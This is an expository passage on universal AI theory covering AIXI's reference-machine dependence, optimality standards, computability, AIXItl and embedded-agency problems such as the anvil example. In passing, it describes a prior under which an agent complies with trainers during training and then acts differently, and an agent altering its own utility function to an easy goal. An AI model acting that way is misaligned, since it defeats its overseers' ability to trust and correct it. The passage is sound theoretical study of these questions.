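A better reference machine would not remove every problem. Hutter had conjectured that AIXI is weakly asymptotically optimal, meaning that it would eventually do as well, on average over time, as an agent that knew its environment from the start. Orseau (2010), in *Optimality Issues of Universal Greedy Agents with Static Priors*, proved that AIXI can fall short of this standard, and extended the result to any fixed prior.

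Leike's doctoral thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), gives a short version of the proof. In its example environment, the agent can always take a safe action that gives a reward of 1/2 per cycle. It can also start a course of action that gives no reward until nearly all the future it cares about has passed. The later the agent starts, the smaller the share of that future that remains when it finishes.

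AIXI may try some expeditions, but it must eventually stop. It always gives the true environment at least some fixed weight *w*, and the safe action is worth 1/2 in that environment, so AIXI can always expect at least *w*/2 from the safe action. It also learns to predict the results of its own policy, so if it kept setting out, it would at some point do so while expecting less than *w*/2. This is impossible because AIXI maximises expected reward.

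A second environment could be identical until AIXI has stopped exploring, then change so that exploring would bring full reward. AIXI would never detect the change, so it would keep collecting 1/2 when it could have had 1. Orseau called this the "good enough effect".

Exploring only where it seems useful is often an advantage, as in the two-environment example. Stopping isn't irrational given the agent's prior, under which further exploration looks like a bad bet. Still, the result shows that a long life does not guarantee recovery from a poor start.

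*Asymptotically Optimal Agents* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) shows that, for all reasonable ways of discounting future rewards, no deterministic agent's performance converges fully to the best possible in every computable environment. For some discount rules, an agent can meet a weaker standard that requires convergence only on average over time, but no computable agent meets even that standard.

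Leike compared the standards that researchers had proposed for calling a general agent optimal:

| Standard | Requirement | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Optimality in the true environment | The highest expected reward in the actual environment | The agent would have to know the environment in advance |
| Pareto optimality | No rival is at least as good everywhere and better somewhere | Every policy meets it |
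| Highest Legg-Hutter score | The highest expected reward under the universal prior | It depends on the reference machine |
| Asymptotic optimality | The gap to the best policy shrinks to zero | AIXI fails it, though some other agents meet weaker versions |
| Sublinear regret | The average reward lost per cycle, compared with the best policy in hindsight, shrinks to zero | Impossible in general, because some mistakes are permanent |

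Agents similar to AIXI do better in narrower classes of environment. Hutter proved that a Bayesian agent approaches optimal behaviour if it considers only environments with finitely many states, where it can always return to every state, and if it plans further and further ahead over time. But such an agent is not universal, because its prior excludes all other environments.

### The search for a natural machine

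Defenders of AIXI can reply that nobody would choose these reference machines. Leike and Hutter themselves call them unnatural, and the machine behind the indifference prior has no programs of *m* bits or fewer. Someone who picked an ordinary programming language would probably not get a dogmatic prior. This reply is plausible, but making it part of the definition would require defining "natural".

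Müller (2010), in *Stationary Algorithmic Probability*, tried to remove the dependence on the choice of universal machine by weighting machines according to how easily others imitate them. His process feeds random bits to one universal machine until it imitates another, then feeds random bits to the imitated machine, and so on. If the process settled into spending a fixed share of its time on each machine, those shares would be natural weights. Müller proved that it never settles for the full set of universal machines. It can settle for a restricted set, but a systematic relabelling then produces another set that is just as good. He argues that the same ambiguity will affect any attempt to remove the dependence on a machine.

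Another proposal accepts a machine only if it can run a standard machine's programs through a short interpreter, and the standard machine can do the same for its programs. The choice of standard machine is still arbitrary, and the test may also admit some dogmatic machines. By Leike and Hutter's formula, the dogmatic machine with *ε* = 0.1 needs only 4 extra bits to run the standard machine's programs. The standard machine's interpreter for the dogmatic machine must include a description of the favoured policy, but "always do nothing" takes very few bits to describe.

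Michael Timothy Bennett rejects the search altogether because he thinks simplicity is a property of the interpreter, not of the world. In *Computational Dualism and Objective Superintelligence* (2023), he points out that software has no effect until hardware interprets it. Performance depends on both the program and its interpreter, so a claim about the program alone is subjective. He calls the opposite assumption "computational dualism", after Descartes's view that mind and body are separate substances. He accepts that changing the machine does little harm in prediction, but cites Leike and Hutter's theorems to show that this is not true of action.

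Bennett (2024) argues formally in *Is Complexity an Illusion?* that the length of a description depends on the vocabulary. In ordinary notation, the polynomial that continues 1, 3, 5, 7 with 33 has a longer description than the odd numbers, but another language could have a single symbol for it. Bennett represents a fact as the set of states of the world in which it holds. If the vocabulary has a term for every such set, every behaviour has a description one term long, so simplicity cannot distinguish between them.

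Bennett suggests that Occam's razor works so well in practice because real systems have limited vocabularies, and processes such as natural selection give short descriptions to rules that are useful for many tasks. He thinks a learner should prefer the "weakest" rule that fits the examples, the one that leaves open the most possibilities. In his experiments, choosing the weakest rule led to successful generalisation 110 to 500 per cent more often than choosing the simplest one.

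Bennett's argument shows that simplicity needs a language, but weakness needs one too, because counting possibilities requires a vocabulary. His proof that weakness is optimal treats all tasks in the vocabulary as equally likely. That assumption, like the equal probabilities for the fruit and the carrot, depends on how one divides up the possibilities. Bennett can answer that a system's vocabulary comes from its physical make-up, not from a convention. But different systems would then have different vocabularies, so his account does not single out one ideal agent either.

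### Supplying experience first

Enough data might make the choice of machine harmless, even if nobody can identify the right one. Genewein and colleagues, who think the choice may matter in practice, suggest collecting as much data as possible from interesting sources and training an approximate universal predictor or agent on it.

This is a good answer for prediction. A gigabyte of data contains 8 billion bits, so even a million-bit interpreter adds little to the average loss per bit. But for an agent, the interpreter's size is a poor guide to its effect, since even a 4-bit interpreter is compatible with a dogmatic prior.

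As Leike explains a theorem of Hutter's, a Bayesian agent can come to act optimally by learning from the history of another policy, if that policy explores enough. However, the agent cannot check when it has seen enough, because that would require knowing the true environment. A training period also cannot rule out every dogmatic prior. The prior might favour a policy of doing whatever the trainers want for a million cycles and then doing nothing. Everything that happens in training would fit this policy, so the agent would have no evidence against the threat when training ended.

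Ebtekar and colleagues build prior experience into the definition. They first explain why every learner needs some bias. Suppose that an unknown rule gives each of 19 inputs one of 19 values, and that a learner has seen the values for 3 inputs. Then 19<sup>16</sup> rules fit what the learner has seen, and for any unseen input, equal numbers of these rules give each possible value. Unless the learner favours some rules from the start, the data don't support any prediction over another. Success on past problems cannot justify the preference either, because generalising from past problems also requires a preference.

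Solomonoff favours short programs. Ebtekar and colleagues concede that "simplicity" can describe any preference, given a suitable language, and replace it with accessibility from an "information vantage point", meaning all the information the learner already has. For example, the text of *Hamlet* is long, but someone who has memorised the play can refer to it with the words "Text of Hamlet". In the formal version, the reference machine has access to all the learner's existing information, and short programs on that machine get more weight.

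There is a proof that another predictor can beat this version of Solomonoff induction only to the extent that its code contains additional information about the data. For example, a program with next year's sports results built in would do better, but nobody can write it before those results are known.

The proposal replaces an arbitrary machine with a fact about the learner's situation, which is a better justification than simplicity itself. But it no longer gives a single ideal, because learners with different information have different optimal predictors. The guarantee also covers only prediction, so an agent with a dogmatic prior can still act badly even if it predicts the results of its own policy very well.

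### Exploring more than AIXI does

A designer can also change the agent. BayesExp, which Tor Lattimore analysed in his 2013 thesis, adds exploration to a Bayesian agent. When it expects to learn enough, it stops pursuing reward and gathers information for one planning horizon. It achieves weak asymptotic optimality on any reference machine if the horizon doesn't grow too fast.

Thompson sampling is a simpler method. The agent picks one environment at random, according to its current probabilities, follows the best policy for that environment for a while, and then picks again. With the dogmatic prior and *ε* = 0.1, about one pick in eleven would come from the ordinary mixture, and the agent would then act without expecting punishment. Leike proved that the expected gap between this agent's performance and the best possible shrinks to zero in every environment it considers.

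These guarantees are weaker than they sound, and an agent can lose a lot of reward in meeting them. Suppose one slot machine always pays 0.99, while one of 100 others pays 1 and the rest pay nothing. Over 100 plays, a Bayesian agent stays with the first machine and earns 1 less in total than an agent that knew which machine paid 1. Thompson sampling tries about 50 machines before it finds that one, and earns about 50 less.

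The problem is worse when mistakes are permanent. Leike gives the example of two environments in which one first action leads to full reward forever and the other to none, with the actions' effects swapped between the environments. The agent can learn which environment it is in only by acting, so no policy does well in both. His guarantee of sublinear regret for Thompson sampling requires that the agent can recover from its mistakes and that its discounting of the future meets some conditions.

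Asymptotic optimality gives an agent no reason to avoid traps. Once it is caught in one, all its actions are equally bad, so whatever it does counts as optimal. Before it is caught, it has to investigate every trap in case there is something valuable inside. Leike and Hutter note that BayesExp must sometimes explore even when it assigns a very high probability to the exploration being extremely harmful or dangerous.

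A sensible agent would take such risks only when they were worth it, but judging that requires a prior that rates the dangers sensibly. Leike and Hutter leave open what would be a good standard of optimality for generally intelligent agents. Since their analysis already allows unlimited computing power, finding such a standard is a conceptual problem rather than a computational one.

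## Whether the remaining problem is computational

Suppose that someone finds the right reference machine and a good standard of optimality. Hutter claims that the rest is computation, but a problem can be "computational" in three quite different ways:

- No algorithm for it exists, as with the halting problem.
- Every algorithm for it is too slow, as seems to be the case with perfect play in chess.
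- A good algorithm exists, but nobody has invented it yet. Until 1969, for example, nobody knew a faster way to multiply large tables of numbers than the schoolbook method.

Better hardware can speed up a slow algorithm, but it can't supply one that nobody has invented. Inventing that algorithm may require new ideas about what intelligence involves, in which case reducing the AI problem to a computational one has not removed the conceptual work.

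### Degrees of non-computability

Logicians use the arithmetical hierarchy to rank problems by how far they are from being computable. Computable problems, for which a program gives the right answer and stops, are at the bottom. Limit-computable problems are higher up. For these, a program can make a series of guesses that settle on the right answer, but it doesn't indicate when they have settled.

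The halting problem is limit-computable. An algorithm can start by guessing that a program runs forever, then run it and change the guess if the program stops. The guess changes at most once and ends up right, but while the program is still running, there is no general way to tell whether the guess is final.

Other problems are harder still, such as determining whether a program will keep printing new symbols forever. Any pause might be permanent, and no method of guessing settles on the right answer for every program. That would require an oracle, an imaginary device that answers halting questions, and each further level of the hierarchy requires a more powerful oracle.

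Leike and Hutter (2015) argue in *On the Computability of AIXI* that an ideal agent must be limit-computable, because an ordinary computer cannot approximate one that isn't. Solomonoff induction is limit-computable. A program can run all other programs in parallel and add $2^{-\ell}$ to its estimate of a string's prior probability whenever a program of length *ℓ* finishes printing that string. The estimate rises towards the true value. A prediction is a ratio of two such probabilities, so its estimates can fall as well as rise, but they still converge.

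In his 2012 survey, Hutter wrote that AIXI's actions are limit-computable too. Three years later, he and Leike examined this claim and found two obstacles.

One difficulty is ties between actions. A program can choose between actions L and R by estimating the value of each more and more precisely. If L is worth 0.3 and R is worth 0.2, the estimates eventually separate and the program settles on L. If both are worth exactly 0.3, the estimates may keep overtaking each other, and the program may never settle. Either action would do, but no program can tell in general that the values are equal. An agent that accepts nearly optimal actions avoids the problem. For example, it can keep its present choice until the other action looks better by a fixed margin, which will happen only finitely often.

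The other obstacle affects agents with an infinite future. Some programs stop producing output, which the theory defines as the end of the environment. Hutter's 2005 definition counts only rewards in futures that go on forever, so its values depend on whether programs will produce output forever. If one action brings a reward of 1 and the environment then ends, while another brings 0.01 and the environment continues forever with no further reward, the agent chooses 0.01. Leike and Hutter recommend a definition that counts every reward the agent receives, which corrects this choice and also brings the agent closer to being computable. Because the mistake was in the definition, an infinitely fast computer would not have corrected it.

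Their results for AIXI are as follows:

| Version of AIXI | Exactly optimal policy | Policy within a small margin *ε* of optimal |
|---|---|---|
| Finite lifetime | At most one level above limit-computable | Limit-computable |
| Infinite future, 2005 definition | At most two levels above | At most one level above |
| Infinite future, revised definition | At most one level above | Limit-computable |

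They also proved that, under the 2005 definition, even nearly optimal policies are not limit-computable for some reference machines. Hutter's 2012 statement concerned a finite lifetime, and for that case the results do not refute it, but it remains unproven. The results do show that a program can approach nearly optimal behaviour if the lifetime is finite or the agent uses the revised definition. The margin *ε* can even shrink towards zero over time, so settling for near-optimality sacrifices little.

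An agent that lives for exactly 100 cycles has only finitely many possible policies, so the best one is a finite table that some program can print. In that sense AIXI is trivially computable for any single finite lifetime, though nobody knows which program to use. Leike and Hutter therefore ask for one program that works for every lifetime.

No such program computes AIXI exactly, whatever the reference machine. If one did, someone could write an environment that contains a copy of the program, gives no reward while the agent follows it, and gives full reward forever once the agent deviates. This environment is computable, so AIXI gives it some positive weight *w*. AIXI also learns to predict its own rewards, so at some point it expects less than *w* from continuing to follow the program. Deviating is worth at least *w*, so AIXI would deviate from the program that supposedly computes its actions,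 which is a contradiction.

How close an ideal agent is to being computable also depends on its utility function. In his defence of AIXI, Wyeth suggested that many other utility functions could replace reward. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) makes this replacement and proves that an optimal policy still exists if the utility function is continuous, meaning roughly that events in the very distant future make little difference. But the paper proves for only some of these functions that a program can approach the agent's expected utility from below.

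Limit-computability has little practical value. Hutter wrote in 2003 that the program's guesses converge extremely slowly and have no direct practical use. An equally serious problem is that someone who stops the program early cannot tell how wrong its current answer is.

### AIXItl

Hutter gets around this by aiming for the best practical program instead of AIXI. He assumes that some program of at most *l* bits, using at most *t* steps of computation per cycle, behaves intelligently. Without this assumption, there would be no hope of AI on a computer. He then constructs an agent, AIXItl, meant to do at least as well as any such program.

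The obvious approach is to run AIXI's formula only on environments that short, fast programs can generate. Hutter rejects this because the agent would be guaranteed to beat only other agents that plan by brute force. In chess, the agent would outplay any program that searches every line of play within a reasonable time, but those programs play very badly.

AIXItl instead considers complete agents as candidates. In every cycle, each candidate outputs an action and an estimate of its expected reward, and AIXItl takes the action with the highest estimate. A bad program could be selected because its estimate is too high, so AIXItl allows only programs with a proof that they never overestimate their expected reward under the universal prior. That expected reward is not computable, but a program can approximate it from below, so estimates that meet this condition can still be arbitrarily close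 to the true value.

The procedure has these steps:

1. Write out every string of a chosen length, *l*<sub>P</sub> bits, and check whether it is a valid proof that some program never overstates its value. Keep the programs that have such proofs.
2. Discard any program longer than *l* bits.
3. In each cycle, run every remaining program for at most *t* steps. If a program has not answered by then, set its stated value to 0.
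4. Take the action proposed by the program with the highest stated value.
5. Receive the next observation and reward, and return to step 3.

If one candidate promises 0.9 without a proof and two others promise 0.4 and 0.6 with proofs, AIXItl follows the one that promises 0.6.

There are about 2<sup>*l*</sup> programs of up to *l* bits, so each cycle takes time on the order of *t* × 2<sup>*l*</sup>. Take *l* = 100, the length of about twelve characters of text, and let each program run for a million steps, about a thousandth of a second on an ordinary processor. A supercomputer that performs a billion billion steps per second would then need about 40 billion years for one cycle, roughly three times the age of the universe.

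Growth in computing power hardly changes this. Genewein and colleagues estimate that effective computing power, which includes gains from better algorithms, grows about tenfold a year. If that continued for a decade and AIXItl used all the extra power, it could search programs 33 bits longer, or about four characters.

The search for proofs takes even longer, although AIXItl does it only once. Checking all the strings takes time of the order of *l*<sub>P</sub><sup>2</sup> × 2<sup>*l*<sub>P</sub></sup>. A proof about a program has to describe the program, so *l*<sub>P</sub> must be larger than *l*, and Hutter expects it to be much larger. With proofs of only 1,000 bits, there are about 10<sup>301</sup> strings to check.

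The guarantee also has gaps, most of which Hutter points out. A program may act well without a justification in the required form. For example, nobody has a proof that a trained neural network's estimates never exceed its value under the universal prior. The network could compete by always stating a value of 0, but it would then lose to any rival with a higher proven value. Another program may never overstate its value, even though no short proof of this exists. And because AIXItl can switch programs in every cycle, a program may have to continue a plan that another one started.

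AIXItl shows that the non-computability of AIXI is not in itself a barrier to AI. If an intelligent program of a given size and speed exists and its worth can be proved, AIXItl is a definite procedure that matches it. But AIXItl takes about 2<sup>*l*</sup> times as long as the programs it is compared with, so it is far from bounded-optimal. Hutter thought that removing this factor without losing generality would "almost certainly be a very difficult task".

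### The fastest and shortest algorithm

A theorem in Hutter (2002) seems to remove such factors. *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems* describes a single algorithm that solves any precisely specified problem almost as fast as the best method for it, even if nobody has discovered that method.

The algorithm does three things at once. It spends 10% of its time searching all possible proofs for ones that show that some program solves the problem within some time limit. It spends another 10% calculating these limits for the given input. With the remaining 80%, it runs the program that currently has the lowest limit, first for 1 step, then for 2, 4, 8 and so on, and switches programs whenever it finds one with a lower limit.

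Let *p* be any program that provably solves the problem, with a provable time limit $t_p(x)$ on input *x*. Hutter's algorithm finishes within

$$5\,t_p(x) + d_p\cdot \text{time}_{t_p}(x) + c_p$$

steps. The middle term covers the calculation of the time limit, which is usually quick. The 5 arises because the repeated doubling wastes at most a factor of four, and the program gets only four fifths of the machine's time. The numbers $d_p$ and $c_p$ depend on the program but not on the input.

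For example, nobody knows whether two *n* × *n* matrices can be multiplied in about *n*<sup>2</sup> log *n* steps. If such a method exists and has a proof, Hutter's algorithm achieves this speed for large enough matrices, apart from the factor of 5. The algorithm can also start from the shortest program that provably solves the problem and add only a fixed number of bits to its length. In this sense, one program is both about as fast and about as short as possible.

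The difficulty is $c_p$, the time needed to find the proof. If the proof has *L* bits, $c_p$ is 40 × 2<sup>*L*+1</sup> times a term that grows with *L*<sup>2</sup>. For a proof of 1,000 bits, about two lines of text, that is more than 10<sup>300</sup> steps. Hutter calls his bounds on these constants "tremendous" and presents the result partly as a warning against the common practice in computer science of ignoring constants.

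By 2002, Hutter had found an algorithm that was, in theory, nearly optimal for every well-defined problem, but programmers still had to invent algorithms. The constant in its running time includes the search for a good method and for a reason to trust it, which is what people ordinarily mean by inventing an algorithm. If "only computation remains" counts this search as computation, the remaining problem includes most of computer science.

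The theorem also does not apply to AIXI directly, because it requires a program that provably gives the right answers, and no program computes AIXI's actions. It does apply to AIXItl, and in 2003 Hutter mentioned it as a theoretical way to remove the factor of 2<sup>*l*</sup>. That would help only if a much faster program provably behaves exactly like AIXItl. As Hutter says, the theorem does not apply to poorly specified problems either, so someone still has to supply the definition.

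### Is every method too slow?

AIXItl's running time shows only that one brute-force method is slow. A proof that every method is slow would have to cover methods nobody has thought of.

In 2024 the cognitive scientist Iris van Rooij and colleagues argued that building human-like AI by learning from data is intractable. They imagined an engineer who can collect as many examples of human behaviour as she likes, each consisting of a situation and what a person did in it. She must find a program, below a given size, that responds as a person might at least slightly more often than chance would. They proved that a fast general method for this task would also yield fast methods, using random choices, for all problems whose solutions are easy to check. Most computer scientists believe no such methods exist.

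The computer scientist Michael Guerzhoy replied that the proof depends on an unjustified assumption about the data. The proof shows that no fast method works for every possible pattern of situations and responses, but human behaviour is one particular pattern, and it may be much easier to learn than the worst case. Similarly, no known method solves every case of the travelling salesman problem quickly, but the shortest route is easy to find if all the towns lie along one road. Guerzhoy argued that repairing the proof would require defining "human-like" precisely and accounting for the fact that every learning system learns some patterns more easily than others.

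Guerzhoy's objection defeats the claim about human-like AI, but not the theorem about arbitrary data. Human behaviour may still be hard to learn, but this proof does not show that it is. The theorem still matters for Hutter's project, because AIXI is supposed to cope with every computable environment, and that generality is what makes the worst case so bad.

Arguments of this kind also rely on conjectures about which problems are hard. One such conjecture is the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which implies that a basic problem in logic takes exponential time to solve in the worst case. Genewein and colleagues list candidate refutations of this hypothesis among recent achievements of AI systems. A successful refutation would not undermine van Rooij's argument, which relies only on a weaker conjecture.

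### Powerful predictors have to be complex

Inventing a good algorithm may be all that remains, but Legg (2006) proved in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* that a predictor that is both computable and very general cannot be as elegant as Solomonoff's theory.

Legg considers programs that are given the start of a sequence of bits and predict the next one. Such a program learns a sequence if it makes no more mistakes after some point. Even with unlimited time and data, every such program gets every bit of some computable sequence wrong. One can construct this sequence by repeatedly running the program on the bits so far and adding the opposite of its guess. For example, if a program first guesses 0 and then always guesses that the last bit will repeat, the construction gives the very simple sequence 1, 0, 1, 0 and so on.

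The program that generates the defeating sequence consists of the predictor plus a few instructions, so the sequence is hardly more complex than the predictor. A predictor that can learn every sequence with a Kolmogorov complexity of up to *n* bits must therefore have a complexity of about *n* bits or more. If it were much simpler, the sequence that defeats it would be among those it is supposed to learn.

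Slightly more than *n* bits are also enough. The predictor can store how many programs of up to *n* bits print forever, which takes about *n* bits. It runs all programs of up to *n* bits in parallel until that many have printed far enough, then follows one that agrees with the data so far. After enough data, only the programs that print forever get that far. The predictor could not work out the stored number from any amount of observation.

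A second theorem limits what people can prove about these predictors. For any consistent formal system of mathematics, there is a number *m* such that, when *n* exceeds *m*, nobody can use the system to prove that a particular program learns all sequences of complexity up to *n*. The argument resembles one that Gregory Chaitin used to prove Gödel's theorem that every such system leaves some truths unprovable. Suppose such proofs existed for a very large *n*. A short program could search through all proofs, find one, and output the predictor it describes. The search program and the number *n* would then be a short description of that predictor. This is a contradiction, because by the first theorem its shortest description has about *n* bits. Legg estimates that *m* is around 1,000 bits for reasonable choices of formal system and reference machine.

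Legg concludes that developing very general prediction algorithms must at some point become "mainly an experimental endeavour". He extends both results to agents that learn from reward, because such agents have to predict their reward. This complicates the plan to derive algorithms from a definition, since the derivation cannot come with a proof of full generality beyond a modest level.

The later history of AI looks much as Legg predicted, though not because of Gödel's theorem. Genewein and colleagues report that the computing needed to reach a fixed level of performance in image recognition has fallen by a factor of about three each year, and they attribute such gains largely to many small improvements rather than a few breakthroughs.

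One of Legg's results makes his theorems less discouraging. A single simple predictor can learn every sequence for which some program produces the *n*th bit within 2<sup>*n*</sup> steps, for all large enough *n*. Before predicting the next bit, it runs all programs of up to *n* bits for 2<sup>*n*+1</sup> steps each and uses the prediction of the first one that fits the data. Sequences that require a complex predictor are therefore so slow to generate that nobody is likely to encounter one. But the simple predictor is also very slow. After 50 bits, it may need about 2<sup>102</sup> steps, or 5 × 10<sup>30</sup>, to predict the next one. If time is unlimited, a simple predictor can learn every sequence that matters in practice, and the remaining difficulty is finding a fast one.

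### Approximations that need not agree

The trick of doing the opposite of what is predicted is older than Legg's paper. The philosopher Hilary Putnam used it in 1963 against the idea of a universal rule for learning from experience. For any computable prior over sequences, one can build a sequence whose next bit is always the one with the lower probability under the prior, or either one if they are equally likely. Each bit has a probability of at most one half given the bits before it, so the first 20 bits have a probability of at most about one in a million. The prior therefore gives the whole sequence a probability of zero, even though the sequence is computable.

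*On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) uses the same argument to show that Solomonoff's prior is not computable. The prior gives every computable sequence some positive weight, and Putnam's construction shows that no computable prior can do this. Solomonoff induction therefore could not be universal if a computer could carry it out. Sterkenburg examines whether the theory escapes Putnam's criticism in some other way and concludes that it does not. Leike also credits him with an elegant proof that a program cannot approach Solomonoff's predictions from below, although it can approach the prior that way.

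Two standard defences of Solomonoff's theory conflict. Defenders answer the objection that the prior depends on an arbitrary reference machine by saying that the predictions of different machines converge as data accumulate. They answer the objection that nobody can compute the prior by saying that people can use computable approximations. But the proof of convergence requires each prior to give some weight to everything the other considers possible. Solomonoff's priors all meet this requirement, whereas two computable approximations may not, because each rules out some computable sequences and they may rule out different ones.

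Nielsen and Stewart proved in 2018 that if one prior assigns positive probability to something another rules out, it also assigns positive probability to shared evidence driving the two towards maximal disagreement. The choice of approximation can then matter forever, even if everyone agrees on the reference machine.

Requiring all acceptable approximations to rule out the same sequences would restore convergence, but it would also add an assumption about the world that goes beyond computability, and the theory was designed to avoid such assumptions. Another option is to adopt Solomonoff's prior itself and use the approximations only to work out what it implies, but it is unclear what it would mean for a physical system to have a prior that it cannot compute. Letting the program run longer as more data arrive does not help either, because the whole procedure is still one computable rule,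 and Putnam's construction defeats it too.

How much this matters in practice depends on where the data come from. If both approximations give some weight to the true source, both learn to predict it and so come to agree. The sequence that defeats a predictor looks contrived, and there is no reason to expect it to arise naturally, but a competitor might produce it. An opponent with a copy of the predictor only has to run it and do the opposite, so if the predictor is fast, the sequence that defeats it is also fast to compute.

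## Whether an agent inside its world is covered

A real agent can meet opponents as powerful as itself, such as one that runs a copy of it. The agent also runs on hardware that the world can heat, damage or rewrite. If AIXI's definition leaves these situations out, a faster computer won't fix the omission, and Hutter's reduction is incomplete.

### Two machines and two channels

AIXI's definition treats the agent and the environment as two separate machines. Only actions and percepts (observations and rewards) pass between them, so no environment can write to the agent's memory, slow its thinking or switch it off. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) compares AIXI to a person playing a video game, who watches the screen and presses buttons but doesn't believe the game is simulating him. Critics call this separation Cartesian, after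 Descartes's dualism.

In 2012, Hutter described AIXI as "embedded in an arbitrary computable but unknown environment", meaning only that the agent interacts with the environment. "Embedded" now usually has the stronger sense that Demski and Garrabrant (2019) gave it in *Embedded Agency*, an informal survey of the obstacles to a theory of embedded agents. In this sense, an embedded agent is a physical system whose parts can change and work against each other. Its models must fit inside the world they describe, and it must reason about itself as an object in that world.

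The separation is also built into AIXI's formula. AIXI values its present options by assuming that it will take the best available action in every later cycle, which the later maxima represent. It never estimates how likely it is to carry those actions out. *Unbounded Embedded Agency* (Wyeth, 2025) illustrates this with Samuel Alexander's example of a robot that cleans up a nuclear disaster site. In some rooms, radiation flips bits in the robot's memory and makes it misbehave. AIXI would keep going back into those rooms, each time planning to behave properly.

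### Why AIXI is missing from its own hypotheses

AIXI considers every environment that a program can generate. If its environment contains a second AIXI, perhaps as an opponent in a game, a program that generated this environment would have to compute AIXI's actions, which no program can do. The true environment is therefore not among AIXI's hypotheses.

Solomonoff's predictor does not have this problem. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* explains that a program can approximate the universal mixture from below, so the mixture belongs to the class of hypotheses it averages. AIXI's policy is outside the class because AIXI must also determine which action has the highest value.

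Solomonoff's guarantee requires the true environment to be in the mixture, a condition game theorists call a grain of truth. Without it, AIXI might still learn to predict another AIXI, but the theorem does not guarantee it.

Giving the agent more computing power does not solve this problem. An agent with a halting oracle could consider every environment that a program with the same oracle can generate, including some that contain an ordinary AIXI. But the best agent for this larger class would have the same problem, because it would be too powerful for any environment in the class to contain.

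Adding the missing agents one at a time does not work either. Suppose player 1's best policy is not among the policies player 2 considers. If we add it, player 2's predictions change, which may change player 2's best policy. The new policy may be missing from player 1's list, and adding it there may change player 1's best policy in turn. The theory needs a class of policies that already contains the best responses to itself. Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer raised this problem in 1993, and for two decades most results about it were proofs that particular approaches could not succeed.

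### The anvil

Rob Bensinger's dialogue *The Problem with AIXI* sets out the consequences for an agent with a body. "Rob" speaks for Bensinger and Yudkowsky, and "Xia" is a fictional defender of AIXI. The dialogue's main example is a robot that runs something like AIXI and could drop an anvil on its own head.

Bensinger argues that AIXI has no hypothesis under which its own calculations depend on an object in the world. A person who knows they think with a brain expects their thinking to stop if the brain is destroyed. If all of AIXI's experience comes from a laboratory, it will probably expect to go on seeing the laboratory after its hardware is destroyed. If it has learned about its camera, it might even expect to see better without the lens.

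Xia first answers that the trainers can reduce AIXI's reward whenever the robot starts to lift the anvil. Rob replies that AIXI would then learn what its trainers consider dangerous, which is not always what is dangerous. It would also notice that punishments follow only when someone's hand is near the button. And trainers can keep most robots away from cliffs, but not one that rescues mountain climbers.

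Xia then suggests adding death to the hypotheses, either as a special symbol or by including programs that halt. Rob answers that simplicity counts against such programs. Whatever the robot has experienced so far, a program that reproduces it and then switches to endless death is longer than at least one program that reproduces it and continues without death. Xia points out that after 12, 10, 8, 6, 4, a Solomonoff predictor would consider it quite likely that the sequence continues to 0 and stays there. Rob agrees but doubts that a robot's memories just before a fall would follow such a simple pattern.

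AIXI's theory did not need the addition, because its hypotheses already include programs that stop producing output. *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2016) treats the probability that the output stops as the probability of death. It proves that AIXI's estimate of this danger correctly converges to zero in a safe environment. But in a risky environment, AIXI also becomes increasingly confident that it is safe.

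For example, suppose an agent gives equal probability to a safe environment and to one that has a 10% chance of killing it in each cycle. The chance of surviving 20 cycles in the dangerous environment is 0.9<sup>20</sup>, or about 12%. An agent that has survived that long therefore lowers its probability of danger from 50% to about 11%, even if the danger is real. It cannot correct this mistake, because the only observation that could do so is its own death, which it cannot learn from.

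People's own survival misleads them in the same way, but they can also watch others die. Bensinger's argument is more convincing here. Someone who sees other people fall off cliffs infers that a fall would kill him too, because he knows he is the same kind of thing. AIXI could learn that robots stop moving after a fall, but it has no way to conclude that it is one of them.

Some defenders reply that AIXI's hypotheses include programs that simulate a world containing a robot very like AIXI. If such programs predict well, they will gain weight, and AIXI will in effect have learned that it has a body. One defender added that predicting what happens after the simulated robot is destroyed is no stranger than a person predicting what happens after his own death. This shows that AIXI can learn a great deal about the robot, but the formula would still choose AIXI's later actions as if they came from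 outside the simulation, even after the robot had been destroyed.

Wyeth reports that Hutter has always insisted that AIXI would not drop the anvil, since people long believed in an immaterial soul and mostly got along fine. Sceptics answered that pain protects people whatever they believe, and that people who cannot feel pain often injure themselves badly. Engineers could give a robot something like pain by lowering its reward when sensors detect damage. The anvil example is therefore weak evidence that an AIXI-like robot would destroy itself in practice, but better evidence that the definition lacks a concept people use to stay alive.

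### An agent that expects to stay the same

Soares makes a related objection with a game called Heating Up. An agent can take one prize from a box, or crack the box open and take all ten. Cracking it requires an enormous calculation, and the box destroys the prizes if it detects too much heat from the agent. Soares argues that AIXI could never understand that thinking harder might make it lose the prizes, because it does not regard itself as a computation running on hardware.

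Wyeth does not think this is a good example. An approximation of AIXI that controls which calculations it runs would learn how those calculations affect the world, including the heat they produce. One that doesn't control them could still learn from experience that it heats up in such situations. He suggests a harder version in which overheating makes the agent take actions it did not choose. AIXI would not learn to expect this because it plans its future actions rather than predicting them.

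He and Hutter devised a variant for such cases, which he now calls hardened AIXI. In every cycle, it uses its past percepts to recalculate what it would have done at each earlier step, and ignores the record of what it actually did. If engineers hold a magnet to one of its circuits, the camera might show its arm moving left when the recalculated action was to move it right. The agent then treats the mismatch as a fact about the world, which it can learn to predict.

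Wyeth proved that if a program can describe the interference, hardened AIXI receives the same percepts, with the same probabilities, as an ordinary AIXI whose environment includes the interference. After some harmless tampering in the laboratory, it should therefore infer that an anvil would permanently spoil its actions. This repair keeps AIXI's prior and formula and changes only what the agent does after actions it would not have chosen. Hardened AIXI still cannot represent the idea that its choices come from the box the anvil would crush.

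An agent might also change itself on purpose. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (2016) extends the theory with actions that alter the agent's future policy or utility function. It concludes that this ability is harmless only if the agent anticipates the effects of a change and judges them by its present utility function. An agent that judges the future by the utility function it will have then could give itself a trivially easy goal. The designer has to choose which utility function the agent uses to judge the future, and that choice can't be settled by any amount of computation.

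Soares considered a cruder form of self-modification that connects the output of AIXItl, Hutter's computable agent, to the agent's own program. He objected that the result would no longer be AIXItl. One reader proposed a protected layer that runs each program AIXItl writes and then restores AIXItl from a backup. This would preserve AIXItl only by building the Cartesian separation into the machine, and the reader conceded that the world could still interfere with the backup.

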